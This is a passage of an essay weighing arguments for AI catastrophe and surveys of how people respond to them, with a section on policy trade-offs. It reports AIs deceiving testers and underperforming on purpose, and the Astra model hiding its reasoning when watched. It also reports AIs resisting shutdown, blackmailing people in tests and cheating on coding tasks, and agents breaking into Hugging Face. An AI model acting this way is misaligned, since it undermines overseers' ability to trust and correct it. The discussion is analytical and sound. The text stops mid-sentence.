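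*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* is much more explicit. It responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked for a standard version of the argument with premises and a conclusion. It has five premises, several of which are broken down further. The premise that AIs will by default want to kill everyone if they don't value human survival depends on three claims: such AIs will act as though they have goals, most goals give a reason to kill people if there is a reliable way to do it that takes few resources, and even careful developers will struggle to prevent this. The author adds that people came to expect disaster by weighing many pieces of evidence, not by a neat deduction, and that the numbered list is only a way to organise the discussion.

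Shared-premise arguments can also have hidden premises. Dynomight's, for example, assumes that the aliens want something. An easy way to check for a hidden premise is to imagine that it is false and see whether the conclusion still seems to follow. If thirty brilliant aliens who wanted nothing would be harmless, the argument depends on the premise, and leaving it unstated doesn't make the conclusion more probable.

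### "Could happen" and "will happen"

Writers can also make premises easier to grant by weakening them, though this usually weakens the conclusion. Suppose a reader won't call any of the four steps likely but is sure that each has at least a 30% chance if the earlier ones are true. She must then accept a risk of at least 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If she gave each step 80% instead, the risk would be about 41%.

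| Conclusion | What would support it | What would be enough to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is possible. | A consistent story in which it happens | Proof that no such story could come true |
| The chance is not negligible. | Some reason to put every step of one route well above zero | Strong evidence that every route is blocked |
| Catastrophe is likely. | Strong evidence for one route, or fair evidence for many | Serious doubt about steps that most of the routes need |
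| Catastrophe is almost certain. | Near-certainty about every step, or about many routes together | One believable way for humanity to escape |

*The Basic Case* concludes that there is a "non-trivial chance" of AI killing everyone in the next few decades. The blogger would bet against it. A commenter made the same distinction from the other side, saying that being unsure whether something is false is very different from being sure that it is true. He was arguing against a 99% risk, not for a 0% risk. The two could disagree about nearly everything in the argument and still both accept its conclusion.

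Critch and Tsimerman describe their scenarios as possibilities that people can work to avoid. They wrote them because people in policy debates keep asking how AI could kill everyone. A possible story is a good answer to that question, but it does little to show how likely the disaster is. Kovarik and colleagues are similarly careful about the hypothesis they examine, that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. In its weak form, the hypothesis holds only in the limit of extreme optimisation, and it isn't a prediction that any real AI will pursue a goal that hard.

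Some writers argue that AI could cause human extinction and then wrongly conclude that it will. Critics make a similar mistake when they refute the stronger claim and then dismiss the possibility altogether. Doubts about two or three of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims are a good reason not to be almost certain of extinction, but someone with those doubts could still reasonably put the risk at 5%.

### Predicting the winner of a chess game

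The writer Richard Hanania doubted that an AI could take over the world, and published some of his readers' replies. One reader couldn't say how an unaligned AI would take over, but also couldn't say which moves Magnus Carlsen would play to win a chess game. The reader thought that in both cases the result is much easier to guess than the steps towards it.

Past records can be enough to predict a result without knowing the mechanism. An insurance company can use records of past fires to estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year, without knowing which ones or why. Chess ratings, which are calculated from past games, predict that a player rated 400 points above an opponent will score about 91% of the available points. But nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. The closest evidence comes from contests within narrow fields, including chess,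 where the best human players no longer have any real chance against computers.

Chess players also agree to a contest, start with the same pieces and can both see the whole board. Carlsen would probably lose to a decent club player if he started without his queen and rooks, and he couldn't win if his opponent kept him out of the room. An AI might start with few resources and under close supervision. So the comparison gives some support to the claim that a much more capable AI would win a contest on roughly equal terms, but not to the claim that an AI would want a contest.

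The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Hanania quotes at length, doubts that intelligence is a single power that engineers can scale up. He argues that an Einstein who thought a thousand times faster would not make science go a thousand times faster, because experiments would still take time. A chess computer can work out the results of a move in memory, but an AI designing a new weapon would probably have to build something and test it. Testing would slow the AI down and give people more chances to notice, though it wouldn't necessarily stop the AI.

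Hanania replied to the reader that people can at least think about the easiest paths and try to close them. Chess players similarly prepare for Carlsen by studying the openings he likes. Several other readers had named engineered viruses as an easy way to kill everyone, which Hanania considered another reason to stop research on making them. The prediction that AI would win might be correct without such details, but people can't use it to decide what to defend.

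### Plans beyond human understanding

If a superintelligence could find moves that nobody can foresee, it might also have plans that nobody can detect. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares this idea to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion.

People have long cited suffering as evidence against the existence of a perfectly good and all-powerful God. The philosopher William Rowe gives the example of a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argues that the suffering doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't, and such a God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that humans know very little about good and evil and God may have reasons we can't understand, so the fact that suffering looks pointless is no evidence that it is.

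John Danaher, a law lecturer, finds the same pattern in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Critics had suggested testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it once it had behaved well for long enough. Bostrom answers that the good behaviour might be the first stage of a treacherous turn, and that an AI could fail difficult tests on purpose to seem weak.

Danaher draws two opposite lessons from the idea that an AI could hide its intelligence, and doesn't choose between them. The first is that the idea leads to absurd results. Critics of sceptical theism say that a sceptical theist who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree can't know whether to help, since the child's suffering might serve some hidden good. Similarly, if AI can hide its intelligence, a self-driving car might already be a superintelligence waiting to act. Past mornings can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, but people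 sensibly ignore that doubt, and perhaps they should ignore this one. The second lesson is that Bostrom is right but not worried enough, in which case people should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system is already deceiving them.

The absurd results come from treating the doubt as all or nothing. Good behaviour in a test is strong evidence about a system too simple to recognise the test, but weaker evidence about one that can. Because people build AI systems, they can also look inside them and try to catch the less capable ones lying, whereas nobody can run experiments on God. It is reasonable to trust a car's software and still want much better evidence about a system that writes its own research plans.

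Danaher mentions another criticism of sceptical theism that also applies to some arguments about AI. If we can't tell what God would do, arguments *for* God's existence fail too, because they also depend on knowing that. Similarly, if nobody can understand a superintelligence's reasons, nobody can be confident that it would seek resources or get rid of people. A writer can claim to know its general aims but not its detailed plans, as in the chess comparison. But the more a writer stresses that we can't understand its mind, the less support there is for predicting harm, which leaves the weaker claim that nobody knows it would be safe.

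Danaher thinks people on both sides need to decide whether a scenario has to be probable or only possible before it counts, a choice he calls the modal standard. Bostrom's treacherous turn is clearly possible, but whether it is probable depends on how training shapes an AI's aims.

### Could evidence count against these arguments?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that no evidence could refute the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They argue that if a theory makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems, nobody can test it until it is too late. They compare the book to theology because it describes beings that nobody has observed and relies on long chains of abstract reasoning.

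One answer to the suggestion that friendly AI systems may be pretending is an analogy. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. This is a fair reply to someone who treats friendliness as a sign of danger. But people trust a colleague's cookies partly because they have eaten thousands of cookies made by other humans, and they have no such experience with systems more capable than themselves.

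Barnett and colleagues want a theory that makes predictions about existing AI systems; they don't demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence of this kind in their book's online appendix, such as models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users, which they see as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are very human, and that most AI systems behave well most of the time. Since both sides can explain the same behaviour afterwards, it does little to show which is right. A better test would be for each side to write down in advance how often it expects a new model to break its rules in an unfamiliar situation.

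The complaint that pessimists' predictions are unfalsifiable also applies to optimists' predictions, because no current system can confirm that superintelligence will be friendly or that it will be deadly. The two sides are much like two engineers watching a reservoir fill, one of whom expects the dam to burst when the water reaches ten metres while the other expects it to hold. They agree about every reading below ten metres, so none of those readings can prove either of them wrong. The engineers can still examine the concrete, compare the dam with others and look for mistakes in each other's calculations.

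Kovarik and colleagues point out that nobody should test the extinction hypothesis directly, and that even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI. They consider whether simplified models could help, using the example of Alice, who has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is aimed at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's argument, however accurate it is about fuel. Likewise, a model for testing arguments about extinction has to include, among other things, an environment that AI can take apart and an outcome that represents human extinction. Each requirement makes the model more complicated, and a model that met all of them might be too complicated to prove anything about.

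They take no position on whether the danger is real, but raise the possibility that it is real and current scientific methods can't detect it. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a lack of scientific proof as proof of safety, and an equally good reason not to be 99% sure of disaster.

Mechanism arguments are easier to test than shared-premise arguments because people can check each step separately. The laboratory trial with novices tested one step of the argument about pathogens. If later trials with better models also found no effect, that route would look much less likely, at least for novices. But refuting one route doesn't refute the others, and the overall claim becomes very hard to test if a defender switches to a new route after every refutation.

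Refuting one route to disaster doesn't refute a shared-premise argument, so critics have to find more general evidence against it. For example, reliable methods for reading an AI's aims would seriously weaken the claim that nobody knows what advanced AI would be like. But a decade without disaster would be very weak evidence against a modest conclusion, such as a 1% risk.

Another way to test a shared premise is to apply it to past cases. The premise that a powerful technology is dangerous if nobody understands its effects would have applied to both nuclear weapons and electricity, and a historian could count how often such technologies proved dangerous. No such count is possible for "the arrival of something much smarter than us would be worrying", because nothing smarter than humans has ever arrived. The nearest cases are the animals that had to live alongside humans, and those are too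 few and too different to give a reliable rate.

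## Which premises do people accept, and which arguments change their minds?

Someone who argues from shared premises usually has to guess whether readers accept them. The main premises in arguments about superintelligence are that it is possible, that people might not be able to control it, and that it would be dangerous. Pollsters have asked AI researchers about similar claims, but they mostly ask members of the public how worried they are, and those answers are harder to interpret.

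### What the public believes

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Britain, France, Germany, Poland and the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in this survey and others were concerned about losing control of AI. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. But people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, and polls generally find that they consider an AI catastrophe unlikely.

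These answers don't conflict, since a person can insure her house against fire without expecting one. But they mean the 60% figure doesn't measure how many people think advanced AI would escape control.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked about likelihood and impact separately. In June 2024, 4,800 Americans rated existential outcomes as less likely within ten years than immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, but gave both about the same score for impact. This is odd if existential outcomes would be catastrophic for all humanity. Perhaps the immediate harms scored so high that the ten-point scale left little room above them, or perhaps people did not take the catastrophic statements literally.

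Several pollsters have asked people whether they agree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports 59% agreement and 26% disagreement. The most common reason for disagreeing, which 36% of the objectors mentioned, was that other problems matter more. People who give this reason may already accept that AI is dangerous, so a better argument for the danger might not change their answer.

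People also seem to think of AI as a problem for other people. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking asked Americans to rate 16 possible concerns about AI, and three-quarters of the concerns had an average score above "somewhat concerned". Respondents worried more about AI's effects on society than on their own lives.

### What AI researchers believe

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked about the premises more directly, surveying 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

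| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly. | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
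| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs. | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The most popular statement is also one of the most modest. Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must think both that people exaggerate the risks and that researchers should be concerned about them. Most respondents would already agree with an argument that concludes only that the danger deserves attention. An argument that relies on current methods leading to AGI would not have persuaded most of them, at least when Field ran the survey. The answers predate the models of 2026, and that premise is probably easier to accept now.

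About half the respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, although only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" at all well. So people can accept an important premise of the power-seeking argument without having read the literature on it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, because people who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded. About ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, so the table's figures for them are especially uncertain.

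### Eleven arguments and 500 people

AI Impacts tested its ten arguments for existential risk on members of the American public. Its report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), describes four rounds with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main round. It calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says nobody carefully checked it for errors.

Each participant first estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. AI Impacts also wrote an eleventh text as a control. It introduced the text as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text's only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

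In the first round, people mostly lowered their estimates after reading an argument for AI risk, even though they often called it fairly compelling. AI Impacts now thinks this happened because it had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. In the second and fourth rounds, AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. It did not randomly choose who saw them, so people in different rounds may have differed in other ways, but the change in direction still suggests that the counterarguments mattered. An argument that persuades people when they read it alone may not persuade them when they also read a counterargument. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether this would make the original argument persuasive again.

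The main round had no counterarguments. After reading, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, and the ten real arguments raised them by about 1.3 percentage points on average.

| Effect on estimates | Arguments | How they relate to the two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Raised them most | Human non-alignment, catastrophic tools, loss of control via speed | All three describe a route, and the first two rely on familiar human motives. |
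| In the middle | Second species, competent non-aligned agents, loss of control via inferiority | The first is the closest of the ten to the alien argument. |
| Near the bottom | Powerful black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics, the text about music | "Large impacts" names no particular route. |
| Last | Expert opinion | It names no route and relies on trust in experts. |

AI Impacts describes the top three arguments as being about normal human processes getting out of hand. They are mechanism arguments, but people already accept most of their premises. The arguments closest to shared-premise arguments ranked in the middle and near the bottom. If the ranking is right, familiar premises make an argument more persuasive, but leaving out the mechanism does not do so by itself.

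The ranking may well be wrong, though. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, about 45 read each text, and for a typical text about nine of them raised their estimates and seven lowered them. A few people answering differently could move an argument several places. The text about music did better than two of the real arguments, which suggests that much of the change in estimates was noise.

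The ratings of how compelling people found the arguments are even harder to use. Every text averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the one about music ranked third. Some people may have meant that it argued well that AI will write songs. One participant rated an argument 4 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

The argument from expert opinion may have had an unintended effect. It was that experts put substantial credence, such as 5%, on human extinction. Participants' median estimate was 11%, so at least half of them would presumably have had to lower their estimates to agree with the experts. A different figure might have had the opposite effect.

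The answer format also affected people's estimates and how often they changed them. People either typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Those with buttons changed theirs about as often as those who typed, which surprised AI Impacts, since a small change of mind would usually stay within one range. People with buttons also gave much lower estimates before reading any arguments. Two of the buttons were for less than 1% and for 1–5%, which may have made low answers seem more acceptable, much as the "1 in X" wording did in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

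### Headlines, articles and a lecture

Larger experiments show that reading about AI risk can change people's answers, but they give little evidence about which argument caused the change. Hoes and Gilardi ran three randomised experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American. Some people read five headlines about existential risk, with short introductions. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

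The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, as if about one reader in four had moved up a point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31, but after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested, that rise could easily have been chance. The question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so readers who came to think a catastrophe was possible would give a higher rating even if they still did not expect one. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms.

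Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions, and found little or no immediate effect. A separate group read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, and 97 of them passed a comprehension test. Afterwards these readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing.

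Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for the first change, which means the answers were that many times more probable if the average view had changed than if it had not. The factor for safety testing was about 37, but the questions on this topic were different before and after the reading, which could explain some of the change. The articles made people more negative about AI, but the result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of it, which is the premise that matters most to the power-seeking argument.

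Kestin and Soares measured opinions before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in about 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and questions from the audience for another 13. People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or similar disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 raising their estimates and 6 lowering them.

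Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard a little about the subject, 10 among those with moderate knowledge and 3 among those who knew a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and the main speaker co-wrote both the book and the study. Some people may also have felt they should agree after hearing about the danger for an hour. Still, the event is a useful contrast to the AI Impacts poll, because this audience's estimates rose even though it heard counterarguments along with replies to them.

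Self-reported changes look much larger. In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, 79% of people said they were more concerned after spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. By contrast, 65% of people in the AI Impacts poll gave the same probability twice. The materials were different, but people asked whether they have become more concerned may also say yes out of politeness.

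Experts seem harder to persuade. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four readings: Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, or an ordinary news story about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated Russell's text most favourably, but no reading had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. When Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked a small group of machine-learning researchers in 2022 to rate introductory readings on AI safety, the researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field to philosophical ones.

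### Eight weeks of discussion

A few minutes of reading may be too little to change an expert's mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a longer project, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 22 people over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were experts concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

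The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Some of this small change came from events outside the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

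Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. The groups also agreed that very capable AI will probably arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

This is some evidence on Dynomight's conjecture that nearly everyone worries about such AI if they truly accept that it will arrive. The sceptics accepted something close to that premise and still gave a very low probability of catastrophe by 2100. But many called their own forecasts worryingly high, and one said a 1% risk is a high risk. So the conjecture fits their views if "worry" means thinking the problem deserves attention, but not if it means expecting disaster this century.

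The definition of catastrophe also made the groups look further apart than they were. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting a million years, but not a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost power to AI. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including very low well-being and the death of half the population, the median estimates were 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

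The sceptics started from the general assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached most continents and the large mammals died out. The concerned group's point is very close to a shared-premise argument, but 80 hours of exposure to people who believed it hardly changed the sceptics' minds. Mechanism arguments did no better, because the sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so they are not typical of other people.

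Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown without help. Learning the answer would, on average, shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would influence them more than theory.

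### Warnings and incidents

The public may be similar in this respect. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal Americans recorded their reactions while listening to messages about AI. The first message said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

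For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering. But the researchers had also changed other parts of the script, which now admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. They did not randomise who heard which version, and they give no sample sizes. The result is a good reason to run a proper experiment on incidents, but it is weak evidence about how large the effect would be.

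Together with the AI Impacts poll, it also casts doubt on whether citing authorities persuades people. An appeal to experts came last in one study, and an appeal to executives failed with half the audience in the other. The reasons may differ, since the experts' estimate of 5% was lower than many people's own, while conservatives may distrust the heads of technology companies.

Participants supported six specific policies, such as a requirement to report incidents, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. This fits the finding that other concerns motivate people more than existential risk does. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of fifteen rounds, each person saw four of 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best,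 followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

That method measures which message people prefer. A person who picks a message about jobs may already have been worried about jobs, while the message about extinction might have changed her mind more. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. Their results support this if the aim is to get people to sign petitions soon, but they don't show which argument would best convince someone that AI could be catastrophic.

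### Does a detailed story seem more probable?

A vivid story could also persuade people more than it should. In 1983, psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described experiments on what they called the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

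In another of their experiments, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe, even though requiring an invasion excluded every other way the suspension could happen.

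*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has many details of this kind. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research, and in one of the two endings misaligned AI kills everyone. The chance that all the details come true is small even if each is likely, but a reader who finds every step plausible may feel that the whole story is plausible too. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

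But a scenario can also give readers a good reason to raise their estimates. Suppose someone put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% because she could not imagine how one would happen. If *AI 2027* shows her a route she had not considered, she might reasonably raise her estimate to 8%. She would be making the mistake Tversky and Kahneman described only if she gave the story a higher probability than AI catastrophe in general. Asking readers for both probabilities would show whether they make this mistake.

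It is also unclear whether the details make *AI 2027* more convincing, since details that make a scenario easier to imagine also give sceptical readers something to reject. Trippenbach and colleagues argue, without having tested it, that the scenario feels unrealistic to the public because people underestimate exponential growth and so dismiss a story that depends on it. In Field's survey, Aschenbrenner's vivid account had no clear advantage over the news story, and some respondents objected to readings that extended a line on a graph into the future.

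### The missing comparison

None of these studies directly compares shared-premise arguments with mechanism arguments. AI Impacts came closest, because its ten arguments include both kinds, but they also differ in subject, tone and how extreme their conclusions are. Field's readings also differ in all these ways and in who wrote them.

A better experiment would separately vary how familiar the premises are and whether the argument describes a route to catastrophe. Researchers would write several texts for each of the four combinations, so that the result would not depend on one unusually well-written text. All the texts would argue for the same conclusion, such as an at least 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century. A control group would read about something harmless, as in the poll that used a text on music.

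Participants would say which premises they accept before reading an argument, then estimate the risk after reading it. Half would read a counterargument before giving their estimate, to test whether arguments that don't describe a specific mechanism hold up better because critics have no particular step to attack. Researchers would randomly vary the answer format and ask again a month later.

The experiment would have to be large. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, researchers need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points between two arguments. To detect a difference of 1.3 points, the average rise in the AI Impacts poll, they need about 5,900 in each group. Asking for estimates both before and after participants read an argument would reduce these numbers, but would also help participants guess what the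 researchers hoped to find. Differences in length would also complicate the comparison, because shared-premise arguments are naturally short. Researchers could give some participants texts of equal length and others the arguments as people normally make them.

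## What action does each kind of argument support?

A reader persuaded by one of these arguments still has to decide what to do. Dynomight conceded that the alien argument implies no particular policy, and Chappell concluded that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions but didn't say which precautions. In the bridge example, the shopkeeper's warning is a good reason to send inspectors, count the lorries and keep a ferry ready, but not to buy bolts. The engineer's warning is a reason to buy bolts, but scaffolding for the repair might put more weight on an already cracked pier.

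### Advice that assumes no particular danger

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* ends with recommendations for people who are agnostic about where the risk comes from:

- Governments, AI executives, public intellectuals and even private group chats should be able to respond sanely to events that nobody foresaw.
- People should understand the technology as deeply as they can.
- People should want peace and the rule of law, and AIs should have the chance to make mutually beneficial trade agreements with them.
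- More speculatively, people might need a lot of AIs around that are wiser than current humans.

The first two would help against almost any danger, but whether the others help depends on the danger. Trade agreements are useful only with AIs that want something and keep their promises. Someone who fears gradual disempowerment would be wary of relying on wiser AIs, because she expects people to lose their influence through that kind of reliance.

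The first recommendation calls for sane responses, which nobody opposes, so it needs more detail before anyone can act on it. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the comments of AI company employees who signed a letter in July 2026. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, would start with more openness about training, the models companies use internally, risks, and safeguards. A law could specify which companies have to report these things, to whom and how quickly, and could fund officials who understand the reports. These measures don't require a theory of how AI would cause a catastrophe.

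Without some idea of a mechanism, officials can collect information, but they will find it hard to decide in advance which results should stop a release. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) describes safety tests of OpenAI's Astra model. Around half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. An official who fears a treacherous turn would find this very alarming, while one who worries mainly about AI replacing workers might set the report aside.

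A shared-premise argument can also support a drastic measure. Closing the bridge protects the town from both bad bolts and cracked piers, and a ban on superintelligence would block every route to disaster that runs through superintelligence, including routes nobody has thought of. But closing a bridge is far more disruptive than inspecting it, so the case for closing it has to establish a much larger risk. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Nate Soares as saying that authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed about it as they do about AI. Soares describes some experts as seeing a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and others as seeing a chance of 90% or more. A reader who puts the risk at 0.01% could reject his comparison and still support inspections.

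### Measures against one danger can worsen another

Amodei points out that different safeguards matter for different dangers. Whether someone can use an AI to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of an AI depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can understand its internal workings, and whether the developer will hold it back if something looks wrong.

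One of his proposals for Congress fits the power-seeking argument well. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. Evaluators could use that time to look for hidden aims before the model influenced its successors.

A company can keep a model's weights private and filter user requests to make engineered pathogens less likely. Anyone who can download the weights can try to remove the filters. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a public letter on open-weight models in the summer of 2026. Amodei cited the danger of people misusing models for biological attacks, but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

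Someone worried about gradual disempowerment might instead want developers to release model weights, so that many people and small businesses could own capable AI rather than rent it from a few companies.

| Measure | Power-seeking AI | Engineered pathogens | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make companies wait before a new model helps to build the next | Gives evaluators time to find hidden aims | Does little about models already in use | Delays the change without removing its causes |
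| Keep weights private and filter requests | Lets developers withdraw a model, but doesn't change its aims | Makes misuse harder | May leave AI in the hands of a few owners |
| Release the weights | Means nobody can recall a dangerous model | Lets attackers remove the filters | May spread ownership and income |

The bottom-right entry is the most doubtful, because a person with a copy of a model but no data centre may still have little bargaining power.

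Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing the weights would halve the risk from gradual disempowerment, raise the risk from pathogens by half, and raise the risk from power-seeking AI by a tenth. One reader puts these risks at 1%, 1% and 3%, and another puts them at 3%, 1% and 1%. Simple addition gives both readers a total of 5%. Releasing the weights would raise the first reader's total to 5.3% and lower the second's to 4.1%. Neither reader could therefore decide whether to support the release from an argument that establishes only the 5% total.

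Slowing down can also have side effects. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines signed the July letter, but akrolsmir reports his warning that many proposals for a slowdown put control of AI in a few hands. Another signatory, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI, was concerned that rules covering only public models might lead companies to keep their most advanced systems private, where only a few people could use them and no independent evaluator could check them.

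Some measures don't conflict in this way and can be taken separately, as long as people know about each risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, mention the falling cost of gene synthesis as one reason why small groups might be able to make biological weapons. If the companies that make DNA to order checked every order for dangerous sequences, an attack would be harder, and the other two risks would hardly change.

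### Could the effort do more good elsewhere?

Even if a danger is real, additional money may be better spent elsewhere. The critic who thought Chappell's 1% too high also argued that AI risk is neither neglected nor tractable. The critic said that companies, universities and some governments already take it seriously and spend a great deal on it, that nobody can do useful research on a technology that doesn't exist, and that governments don't know what to regulate, short of banning AI research altogether.

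People who compare charitable causes often combine these considerations in a formula:

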